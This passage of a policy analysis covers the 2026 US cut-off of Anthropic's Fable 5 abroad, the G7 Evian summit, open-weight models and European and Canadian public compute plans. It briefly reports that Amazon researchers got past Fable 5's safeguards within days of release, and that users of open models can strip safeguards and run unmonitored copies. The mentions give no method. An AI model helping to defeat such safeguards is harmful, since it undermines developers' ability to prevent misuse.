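Competition authorities had mostly asked what a powerful company might do to its customers and rivals. The cut-off showed allied governments that Washington could use such a company against them even if the company objected. If the European Commission had ordered Anthropic to restore Fable 5 in Europe, as it ordered Meta to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp, Anthropic could not have complied without breaking American law.

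The chokepoint effect that Farrell and Newman describe is especially quick with AI models that run on their developers' servers. A factory can keep using an American machine it bought before an export ban, at least until it needs spare parts, but a customer who uses a model over the internet loses access the same day.

Competition between American companies gives foreign customers little protection against a cut-off ordered by the US government. Suppose a foreign hospital uses models from two American suppliers, and each has a 1-in-20 chance of a technical failure on the day the hospital most needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 400. If there is also a 1-in-50 chance that the government has ordered both suppliers to cut off foreigners, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 45. With a third American supplier, the chance of losing all of them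 would be barely lower.

The cut-off probably did little damage abroad. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and any that did could go back to an older model. The same order would do far more harm if it covered a model that hospitals and tax offices had used for two years. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels research group, told the Associated Press that the order showed how countries such as Canada could be left "in an extremely vulnerable position" (Newsday, 2026).

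The political scientist Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, describes two shocks that changed how G7 leaders saw their interests. The release of an earlier Mythos model exposed weaknesses in their countries' computer systems, and then the American government withheld the latest models, including some that could have helped allies find those weaknesses. Kirton wrongly attributes the ban to an executive order. The executive order of 2 June had set out a voluntary process, which companies and allies had ten days to rely on before the government used a different power to impose the ban.

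### Lunch with the company heads

The leaders had lunch with the heads of about a dozen AI companies on 17 June, the last day of the summit. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis. Companies from every G7 country attended, including Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. Sarvam AI came from India, a guest at the summit.

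Bitter describes this as the first time that heads of AI companies attended a working session with G7 leaders. Kirton counts it as the leaders' second session with business, after they met internet executives at Deauville in 2011, also under a French presidency.

Altman asked for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing models, provide impartial analysis of their risks and give countries a place to cooperate. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told the leaders, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

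Amodei and Hassabis reportedly went further in a closed session and called for a coalition led by the United States. Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted structured access to frontier models, trade in chips and components that excluded China, and cooperation against cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Structured access means a developer gives different users different levels of access, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Italy or Canada might get a model sooner through this coalition than through Altman's forum, which would give them a say in how governments judge models, but Washington would have more influence over the conditions of access.

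None of these proposals would reduce the leading companies' share of any market. Common standards could even help those companies if they became a licensing requirement that newcomers could not afford to meet. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, came closest to asking for more suppliers. He said democracies should make sure the G7 produced both the most capable AI and the second most capable. If the second came from outside the United States, allies would have an alternative supplier, a role Cohere would like to fill.

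The European leaders mainly asked for access. French President Emmanuel Macron thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, and said it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best ones. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted the technology to be available to all countries, but added that Europe had to catch up.

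### What the leaders adopted and what Macron described

The leaders adopted nine statements at Evian, on subjects from Ukraine to cancer. None was mainly about AI, though one dealt with children's safety online. Frontier models appear in a single paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026).

In that paragraph, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies, and to consider its effects on productivity and jobs. They ask the G7's cyber expert group to share more information "as appropriate", and encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other. The leaders set no deadline and do not mention access to models, the cut-off or competition among AI companies. They mention technology companies only as participants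 in the discussion.

Macron told reporters the same day that the leaders had agreed on much more (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*).

| | The growth statement | Macron's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who would cooperate | Finance ministers, central banks, cyber experts and cybersecurity agencies | "A number of democracies" |
| What they would do | Discuss AI and share information | Build a platform with common standards for frontier models |
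| Access to American models | Not mentioned | Progress expected within weeks |
| Next step | No date | A ministers' meeting in September |

Both versions could be accurate. Leaders can reach an understanding over lunch that none of them wants to put in writing, and Macron spoke of something they were "working on building". But Macron could give his account without Trump's consent, which the written text needed. As host, he also had a reason to present the summit as a success.

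Bitter quotes a further commitment by the leaders to share data and develop impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. Those words are not in the growth statement, so they are not evidence that the statement's AI paragraph went beyond discussion and information sharing.

Two other passages of the growth statement could be quoted against the cut-off, but their context suggests that the leaders meant other things. The leaders "call on all countries to avoid arbitrary export restrictions", five days after the United States imposed an export restriction that many allies considered arbitrary, but the sentence is in a paragraph on energy, farm supplies and the Strait of Hormuz. They also promise to identify weaknesses in critical technologies and reduce "excessive dependencies". That promise is in a paragraph on state subsidies and overcapacity, which are usually G7 complaints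 about China.

The leaders agreed on the source of their dependence in critical minerals, where China is the main supplier, and could be specific about it. Their declaration on minerals came with 195 projects and €64 billion of joint investment, according to Macron. They adopted nothing comparable on AI, where the other members depended on the United States.

Macron's forecast about access came true when Fable 5 returned two weeks after the summit, but the summit was probably not the cause. Anthropic's account of the settlement describes negotiations with American officials and a new classifier, and does not mention Evian. Pressure from allies may have made officials more willing to settle, but there is no public evidence of it.

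### "Trusted partners" and the September meeting

The main idea for avoiding another cut-off was to give selected foreigners a secure place on the American list. Reuters reported on 16 June, citing unnamed sources, that the leaders were discussing a "trusted partners" scheme. The Straits Times explains that the partners could be countries or companies, and that they would use American models to strengthen their cyber defences.

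Trump's order of 2 June had already used the term "trusted partner" for organisations that would get early access to powerful models. The order does not say whether foreign organisations could qualify. The Evian idea may therefore have been a request to open an American programme to allies rather than a plan for a new international body. The National reports that Europeans were expected to lobby to be considered a trusted partner.

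The choice between countries and companies as partners would strongly affect which businesses got access. If Germany were the partner, any German business that met the conditions could apply. If the partners were individual companies, a large bank might get a model that could find security flaws in its software while a smaller competitor had to wait. A scheme meant to make allies safer could then strengthen their largest companies. Applying to the American government might also be easier for a bank with a Washington office than for a regional hospital.

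No agreement on the scheme appears to have followed. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had spoken to G7 counterparts that day about a "technology stability board" to evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). It is unclear whether this was the September meeting Macron had announced. Prime Minister Mark Carney had said the week before that such a body would make sense if it resembled the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system and makes recommendations. A board of that kind could not compel the US government to share a model, even if it judged the model safe.

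G7 digital ministers, including the United States, met online on 20 October to follow up on Evian. They discussed security and the protection of children (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). France issued a statement on frontier models in its own name as chair. It covers cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and AI help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The ministers wanted a more consistent approach to sharing information about risks and incidents, and discussed precautions developers could take before and after releasing a model. They preferred to build on existing work, such as the Hiroshima reporting scheme, and on voluntary cooperation with developers.

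This account of the October meeting includes no access scheme. The closest equivalent to Macron's platform is a high-level group that would coordinate the G7's separate tracks if a serious AI problem developed quickly. The ministers considered the group as one option but did not set it up. They had four existing channels to connect: those for digital policy, cybersecurity agencies, financial regulators' cyber experts and foreign ministries' work on cybersecurity. Judging by their descriptions, none of the four is responsible for export controls, so another order like the one in June could fall outside all of them.

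The shift from access to safety is understandable, because Fable 5 was available again, so access was no longer urgent, and all the members could agree that AI should not help build weapons. Before the cut-off, at a meeting in Paris on 29 May, their digital ministers had already recognised that malicious users could misuse AI and promised a pro-innovation approach to the risks, according to Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026). On access, the other six members wanted something that only the United States could give. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will decide whether the subject returns to the agenda.

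### Whether access deals reduce dependence

The first argument for a deal is that allies need models like Mythos now to defend themselves. Criminals and foreign intelligence services will use the best AI they can get to look for flaws in banks, hospitals and power grids. Defenders who have to wait three years for a European equivalent of Mythos will be exposed in the meantime. A deal could also replace sudden orders with agreed rules. Six months' notice of a cut-off, for example, would give a hospital time to move to another supplier.

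Allies have something to offer in return for access to models. The restrictions on chip trade that Amodei proposed would be hard to enforce without Japan or the Netherlands, where ASML makes its chipmaking machines. Kirton argues that the United States cannot protect its computer systems or stay ahead of China without "critical inputs" from its G7 partners. If the United States received such inputs in exchange for access to models, it would lose something by cutting off that access.

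Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues, on the contrary, that a deal would give the United States a new source of influence and divide the West into ranks, because Washington would decide which allies it trusted, what they could use the models for and under what conditions. A top-ranked ally might hesitate to fine an American company, or to vote against Washington on an unrelated matter, for fear of being demoted. Europe already relies on American chips and cloud services, and a deal would add a more sensitive dependence.

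Reliable access to American models could also weaken European alternatives. Suppose European banks spend €1 billion a year on AI for cyber defence, all of which goes to European developers if the banks cannot buy American models. If they can buy them, and the American models are better, perhaps €800 million goes to the United States instead. The banks are safer while the deal lasts, but after five years European developers have earned €1 billion from them rather than €5 billion. If Washington then ends the deal, the banks have less to fall back on.

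Al Majalla also points out that a total ban would push allies to develop alternatives. The cut-off did more to build support for European AI than a generous access programme would have. Macron asked for access but promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. Earlier that month, the EU had announced its own plans to build up European AI.

Using American models while funding alternatives is probably the best option for countries that cannot yet build a frontier model themselves, because access improves their security immediately and the alternatives will take years. It works only if governments keep paying for the alternatives while the American models are available, even though the alternatives will seem least necessary then. If the terms of access let an ally hold a working copy of the model in its own data centre, it could keep using the model after a cut-off and lose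 only the updates, though Anthropic and the American government would probably object to the risk of theft.

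## Open models as a remedy: the G7's 2026 work on AI openness

G7 digital ministers endorsed openness in AI on 29 May 2026, two weeks before the American government's order against Anthropic. They presented it mainly as a way to spread AI among businesses. The cut-off gave allies a second reason to want openness, because anyone can download an open-weight model and the copy would keep working through another cut-off.

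### The OECD's economic case

France, which held the G7 presidency, asked the OECD for a discussion paper before the ministers met. The paper, *Benefits of AI openness*, covers much more than models. According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, the paper defines openness as broad public availability of, and easy access to, model weights and code, datasets, documentation, safety tools and computing resources. By that definition, a government that lets start-ups use its supercomputer makes AI more open even if it never releases a model.

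The OECD estimates that open models reach about 90 percent of the performance of closed ones at launch, often at a much lower price. If a closed model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, an open model with 90 percent of that score answers 72 correctly and makes 40 percent more mistakes. The extra mistakes may be acceptable when drafting letters but not when checking drug doses.

The saving also depends on scale. According to UkrINTEI's *ОЕСР*, a Ukrainian summary of the paper, closed models in the cloud remain cheaper for small workloads because they are easy to set up, while organisations with heavy use can save a lot by running an open model on their own or rented chips. Suppose a closed model costs $2 per million tokens, and renting enough chips to run an open one costs $20,000 a month. The two cost the same at 10 billion tokens a month. A law firm that uses 1 billion would pay $2,000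 for the closed model instead of $20,000 for the chips. A bank that uses 50 billion would save $80,000 a month with the open model, if the same chips could handle the load.

The OECD also found a statistically significant positive relationship between open-source AI activity and economic growth in 33 countries. It measured this activity by contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This is weak evidence that openness causes growth, because a growing economy can also employ more programmers, who contribute more code. The paper leaves out the risks of openness, so it cannot show whether the benefits outweigh them.

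### What the ministers adopted

In the G7's (2026) *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology*, ministers credit openness with spreading AI, helping researchers collaborate across borders and turning discoveries into products faster. They cite the OECD paper on the benefits of openness. They also adopted the G7's (2026) *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language*, which is mostly about vocabulary. Some developers call a model "open" when they have released only part of it or restricted its use, a practice known as open washing. The ministers proposed four labels.

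| Label | What the developer releases for free | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, code for running and training the model, and all training data | Open source |
| Open Source AI | The same, but with a detailed description of any data that it legally or technically cannot share | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and the code for running the model | Open source |
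| Weights Available AI | Weights and the code for running the model | Restricted, for example by country or commercial use |

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, spent three months helping to draft the G7's text. It notes that the G7's criteria for "Open Source AI" broadly follow its own but allow developers fewer reasons to withhold training data (Open Source Initiative, 2026).

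The labels could help a start-up avoid building its product on a model whose licence forbids that use. They would also change how people describe some well-known models. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. If that licence restricts any kind of use, Kimi K3 is "Weights Available" in the G7's terms.

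The ministers adopted the OECD's claims about growth and value for money. They also listed "strategic digital autonomy" as a benefit, their closest reference to dependence on foreign companies. However, none of their labels requires access to computing power, which the OECD counts as part of openness. They did not promise to release models, pay for them or prefer them when governments buy AI. The text on openness is explicitly non-binding.

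Neither text mentions market power. The Rome communiqué had endorsed openness as a response to concentrated control of AI's inputs, but the ministers left the issue of competition in those inputs to the December summit. The American government can more easily sign a text about growth than one about the power of American companies.

### How a free model can weaken market power

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls the supply. Ten cloud companies can offer the same model, and customers can switch between them over price without changing models. As a result, none can charge much more than its costs, which are mainly chips and electricity. Small firms also benefit because they can buy access by the token instead of renting chips.

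Customers can also run the model on machines they control. Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer then receives no data and cannot change or withdraw the model. For example, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April by running it on Nvidia chips in the cloud instead of using DeepSeek's own service.

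Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further on their own data. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight model Gemma as the basis for its national language model, according to a Tony Blair Institute report. The OECD expects openness to move more of the industry's value to businesses and public institutions that adapt models to local needs.

A free open model also limits what the developers of closed models can charge. Suppose an insurer values a closed model's work at $100 per thousand claims, and an open model's at $85 because the open model makes more mistakes. Running the open model costs $10, so the insurer gains $75 by using it. The closed model's developer can charge at most $25, because at any higher price the insurer would do better with the open model. If no open model could process claims, the developer could charge almost $100.

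The price differences can be very large. In one AISI test, a long run cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model made less progress in the test.

Many customers have nevertheless kept paying for closed models. The researchers Nagle and Yue found that closed models had close to 80 percent of use and nearly 96 percent of revenue on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, according to MIT Sloan. These figures imply that closed models cost about six times as much per token on average. Nagle notes that OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to use open models, so closed models may have had a higher share elsewhere.

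By July 2026, Chinese open-weight models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, with two-thirds of the activity. The American models, with the remaining third, would earn about three-quarters of the revenue if they still cost six times as much per token. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, the cost of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it, but customers keep paying for the best closed models because by then those can do more valuable tasks that open models cannot. Open models therefore do limit prices, but they limit them most for tasks that only the best models could do some time ago.

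### What openness leaves concentrated

A free model still needs expensive hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone. Nvidia's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, so storing the weights takes at least four chips. Smaller models run on a good personal computer but are much weaker. On one index, the best closed model scored 65 in late November and the best open model scored 47. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which people can often run at home, scored 20.

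Open models may increase demand for Nvidia's chips and for space in the cloud giants' data centres. Amazon released Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Although Amazon gives the model away, it can earn money if customers rent its computers to run it. The OECD says open-source development lowers the cost of entry and puts pressure on prices, but warns that it can also create bundles and common standards that reinforce a leading company's position.

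Open models also depend on someone paying to train the next model. A downloaded copy works indefinitely, but it falls further behind with each new release, and its users usually cannot afford to train a successor. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and attributes this partly to the difficulty of making money from models that anyone can download.

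The sponsors may therefore stop supporting open models. Alibaba has not released the weights of its larger Qwen 4 model and sells access to it instead. Google released no new generation of Gemma, the model Ukraine relies on, between April and late November. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from a British group that promotes open technology, reports that China's latest five-year plan puts more emphasis on making money from open source. Customers can move to another host if prices rise, but they have no similar option if the only developer of a good open model stops publishing.

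Openness does little to reduce the platforms' control over distribution either. Anyone can build an assistant on a free model, but Google still decides which assistant comes with its phones, and Meta could ban the new one from WhatsApp as it banned ChatGPT. The platforms can also use the free model in their own products, which could lower the cost of Meta's assistant as much as a rival's.

### How far open models are behind

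The strength of all these effects depends on how good the open models are. CAISI concluded in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed much like OpenAI's GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI says it settled on its tests before seeing the results. CAISI also included private tests, so developers could not easily train a model on the questions. On problems from one mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 92. But on CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

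CAISI is not neutral, since NIST, the agency it belongs to, describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. But another comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models lagging by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. CAISI's figure is therefore probably the better guide for a company that wants to use DeepSeek V4 Pro on unfamiliar problems, such as errors in its own software.

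CAISI's method also shows roughly what the lag means in practice. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, scored 1,260, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

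Other estimates mostly fall between three and seven months. The table includes figures from the research group behind Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Source and date | Open model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | 4 months on average |
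| AISI, July 2026 (cybersecurity only) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 (cybersecurity only) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days |

The lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. All these estimates compare open models with closed ones already on sale, so they leave out any better models the American companies have not released.

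How strong a model looks can also depend on the test. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in July, it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in a test of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The British and American testing institutes then found it "significantly below" the newest leading models in cybersecurity (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

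Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could widen to nine months because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have made it harder to use their models' output to train new ones.

### Independence from America with Chinese models

The cut-off in June made open models more attractive to America's allies, but the best of them came from China. OpenUK argues that American restrictions on chips and models have driven users towards Chinese open models, perhaps unintentionally. A French ministry that wants to depend less on Washington can download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free, but may not want its public services to rely on a Chinese company.

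Running the model in a French data centre removes some of that concern. Moonshot would not see the ministry's data, and Beijing could not switch the model off. The model might still contain hidden security flaws or give slanted answers about Taiwan. CAISI's duties include looking for both kinds of problem in Chinese models. Weights alone reveal little about how a developer trained a model, so the ministry would be better off with a model that met the G7's criteria for "Open Source AI".

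Future versions are a bigger problem. The Chinese government could tell companies to stop releasing their best weights. The US government can also slow releases by restricting chips, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that the developer of the GLM models had delayed releases because it lacked chips. Canada or Germany could therefore lose its supply of new open models because of a decision in Beijing or Washington.

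American open models partly solve this problem. The US government could stop Amazon from publishing the next version of Ergo, but it could not remove the copies that Europeans had already downloaded. An American open model therefore protects an ally from a sudden cut-off better than an American closed one does. By Raschka's measure, though, Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in capability.

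The American government has its own reasons to encourage such releases. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America has bet on frontier models and could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. But the government could also try to keep the Chinese models out. OpenUK describes rumours in July of an executive order against them, followed by talk of informal pressure on American users. If the United States extended that pressure to its allies, those countries could lose access to the best open models for political reasons, even though the files were still free.

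For most G7 members, an open model is now more useful as a backup than as a replacement. A hospital could use the best American model and keep an open one tested and ready on computers in its own country. If it lost access to the American model, it would get slower or less accurate help instead of none. It would have to pay for the backup computers, but could use them for simpler work in the meantime. Some governments also want to fund European models, which would give them more control over future versions.

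### The misuse objection

Nobody can recall an open model, so a hospital can keep using one despite an export ban, but the developer also cannot stop a criminal from using it. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers and repair weak safeguards, as Anthropic did with its new classifier in June. AISI warns that developers permanently lose these options once they release the weights. Users can then remove the safeguards and run copies where no one can monitor them.

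Defenders of open models reply that openness also helps safety research. Some of this research, including work by AISI's staff, needs access to the weights, and open models let universities do it without a contract with OpenAI or Anthropic. Defenders add that closed models are not safe either, since Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. This second argument is only partly convincing, because Anthropic could correct the weakness for every user at once.

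The delay before open models catch up also helps defenders. A bank can use the best closed model to find and repair its weaknesses before criminals have an equally good open model. AISI estimates that defenders have four to seven months to do this, down from six to ten for open models released in most of 2025. Many organisations need longer to update their systems, and criminals may not need the best model. Epoch AI found in October that an open-weight model could work out how to attack a browser from security fixes that the browser's users had not yet received.

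A G7 ban would remove American and European open models from the market, but Chinese developers could keep publishing theirs. That would make the allies' dilemma worse, which is a strong argument against a general ban. It is a weaker argument for releasing a model more dangerous than any open model already available, because the release would add to what criminals can do.

Developers could instead test each model first and delay releasing the weights of the most dangerous ones to give defenders time to use them. AISI also sees promise in combining safer training, better safeguards, audits and controls on access, though it says no current approach guarantees safety. Delays would weaken competition. If a developer waited six months to release a model that was already six months behind the frontier, its users would get a model a year behind, and closed developers could charge more in the meantime.

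In May, the G7 ministers acknowledged concerns about security and harmful uses, but did not say when a model would be too dangerous to release. They left the detailed assessment of risks to "future work" and described those risks as coming from AI that is "not fully open", which covers both closed models and most open-weight ones.

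## Public computing power and national AI industries

An open model is free to download, but someone has to own the chips that run it and pay to train its successor. In early June 2026, about a week before the American government cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's best models, the EU and Canada each published plans to own more chips and fund more training at home. Politicians call such plans digital sovereignty, a label that covers four policies with different effects on the concentration of power.

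### Four policies under one name

| Policy | Example | Concentration it can reduce | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared machines for researchers | A public supercomputer | AI companies' control over who can study and test large models | The machine ages quickly |
| Subsidised capacity for firms | Help with a start-up's computing bill | The cloud giants' market power | The subsidy ends up with the cloud giants |
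| State purchases from home suppliers | A ministry reserves sensitive contracts for domestic clouds | Dependence on another country | Higher prices for taxpayers |
| Backing for a national champion | A government buys shares in a model developer | Dependence on another country | A dominant firm at home with friends in government |

The effect of a computing subsidy depends heavily on where recipients can spend it. If a Toronto start-up can spend a C$1 million grant on Amazon's cloud, the grant helps it compete with larger developers but adds to Amazon's revenue and to Canada's dependence on foreign suppliers. If the start-up has to use a Canadian cloud, the grant may buy less computing power, but Canada gains a stronger supplier.

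### Canada: a supercomputer, data centres and a champion

Canada's programme began as a way to give researchers and young companies more computing power. The 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion over five years. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* allocates up to C$1 billion of it to public machines, C$700 million to private data centres and C$300 million to helping businesses buy computing time. The government called for proposals for the main supercomputer in April 2026, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives 2031 as the deadline for building it. In the meantime, up to C$200 million will go to expanding existing machines.

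On 4 June 2026 the government published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which addresses foreign dependence more openly. It calls for infrastructure that a foreign government cannot restrict or withdraw.

The plan combines all four policies. Besides the supercomputer, it adds C$700 million to the fund that helps small and medium-sized companies pay for compute. It makes the federal government an "anchor customer" for Canadian AI companies, to give them steady revenue while they look for buyers abroad. It also creates a C$500 million fund that can buy shares in these companies.

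Private partners have proposed data centres with 850 megawatts of capacity by 2030, which could later grow to 2.3 gigawatts. The government cites an estimate that commercial users in Canada will need 5.5 gigawatts by 2030, so the proposed centres would meet about 15 percent of that need in 2030, or 42 percent at full size. The government expects large foreign cloud companies to supply much of the rest and says they are welcome, but it wants an alternative to them for the most important work.

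Canada's main partner is Germany. The two countries launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 to share digital infrastructure, use common AI models and agree on ways to test them. In April, Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments, announced plans to combine with the German developer Aleph Alpha. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) presents the deal as an alternative to depending on a single supplier. Schwarz Digits is part of the Schwarz Group, the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl. The group planned to invest €500 million in Cohere, and its cloud service will host the combined company's systems.

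In September, Cohere agreed terms to buy the German company Aleph Alpha, including headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026). Aleph Alpha's shareholders were to receive one Cohere share for every nine of their own, but the purchase had not closed by 29 October. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* cites a source who called Aleph Alpha's public contracts a major attraction for Cohere. Aleph Alpha's customers include Germany's digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg.

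That day, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Canada would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists the conditions. Cohere must stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada. By 2030, it must also create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional Canadian computing infrastructure. The government will pay in stages as the company reports on its progress.

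The government has not said how large its stake will be. Cohere (2026) was seeking up to C$7 billion from all investors at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, which suggests that the government's stake will be about 4 percent. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, told BetaKit that the investment gives Canada "a seat at the table" (*Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake*). A 4 percent shareholder can't normally outvote the others, so the government's influence probably comes more from its ability to hold back later payments. That influence will fade once it has made the last payment.

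### The EU: factories, gigafactories and procurement

The EU runs AI factories, which are public supercomputers with staff who help researchers and companies use them. EuroHPC, the supercomputing body of the EU and its member states, oversaw 19 of them in July 2026. It also had 13 smaller offices that helped start-ups and other small companies for free, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026).

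The planned AI gigafactories are much larger data centres, with more than 100,000 AI processors each, according to the German research ministry. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the plan in February 2025, and EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven sites on 30 July 2026. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that EuroHPC has since extended the deadline for one of the two categories to 30 December. The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and each site should open within 18 months of that decision, so even on schedule the first might not open until the second half of 2028.

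The Commission hopes for €30 billion of investment, of which up to €10 billion would be public. Companies and investors would build and own the sites, while the EU and national governments would pay in advance for part of the computing time. This promised income would make it easier to raise the rest of the money.

So far, governments have promised much less than €10 billion. Eighteen of the 27 member states had pledged about €3 billion in total, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The Dutch government said its budget had no room for a commitment. National money must at least match the EU's contribution to each site, so pledges of €3 billion would bring in at most €3 billion from the EU. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that only €1 billion of the EU's promised €5 billion is available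 now. The rest depends on a budget for 2028 to 2034 that member states have not yet agreed on.

Fakti.bg's report, based on unnamed participants in the bidding, also says that few European companies want to rent enough chips to train their own large models. Bidders must divide capacity equally between training and running models, while industry experts put current demand at about 30 percent training and 70 percent running. At that ratio, a site that rented out all its capacity for running models would rent out only three-sevenths of its training capacity, leaving more than a quarter of its chips idle. The owners could avoid this if the rules let them move chips from one use to the other.

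The Commission also wants to change what governments buy. The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) describes a package presented on 3 June 2026, with two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud services and AI, and strategies for open-source software and for AI in energy. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists the package's headline sums, including €120 billion for semiconductors and €200 billion for data centres. The Commission hopes others will invest most of this money.

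The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would speed up permits for data centres, aiming to triple the EU's capacity in five to seven years. It would also have member states assess how much their public services depend on foreign technology, and it would set common rules for public purchases, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Public bodies would favour European suppliers only for the most sensitive contracts.

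That limit keeps the cost down. If a government spends €1 billion a year on cloud services and European suppliers charge 20 percent more, buying everything from them would cost an extra €200 million a year, while buying only the most sensitive tenth would cost an extra €20 million.

The draft Cloud and AI Development Act sorts cloud services into four levels of sovereignty and includes a clause that could let non-European providers qualify for the third. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* (2026) expects the large American cloud companies to lobby over these definitions. If their European subsidiaries qualified easily, a ministry could follow the new rules and keep its current supplier. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the law.

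### The pledge of December 2026

Eight companies promised to cooperate on AI at a summit in Paris on Wednesday 2 December, according to Boursorama (2026). Hürriyet Daily News dates the announcement a day later. Mistral AI and ASML will develop European computing capacity for advanced models. ASML already owned about 11 percent of Mistral after investing in it in 2025. BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML will set up chip design centres. Airbus and Mistral will use AI to help design and certify lower-emission aircraft, and BMW, Siemens and Mistral will build models for designing and testing cars.

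The chip centres will do little to weaken Nvidia's position. They will design chips for cars, aircraft and robots, while gigafactories need chips for data centres. Another company would also have to manufacture the chips they design.

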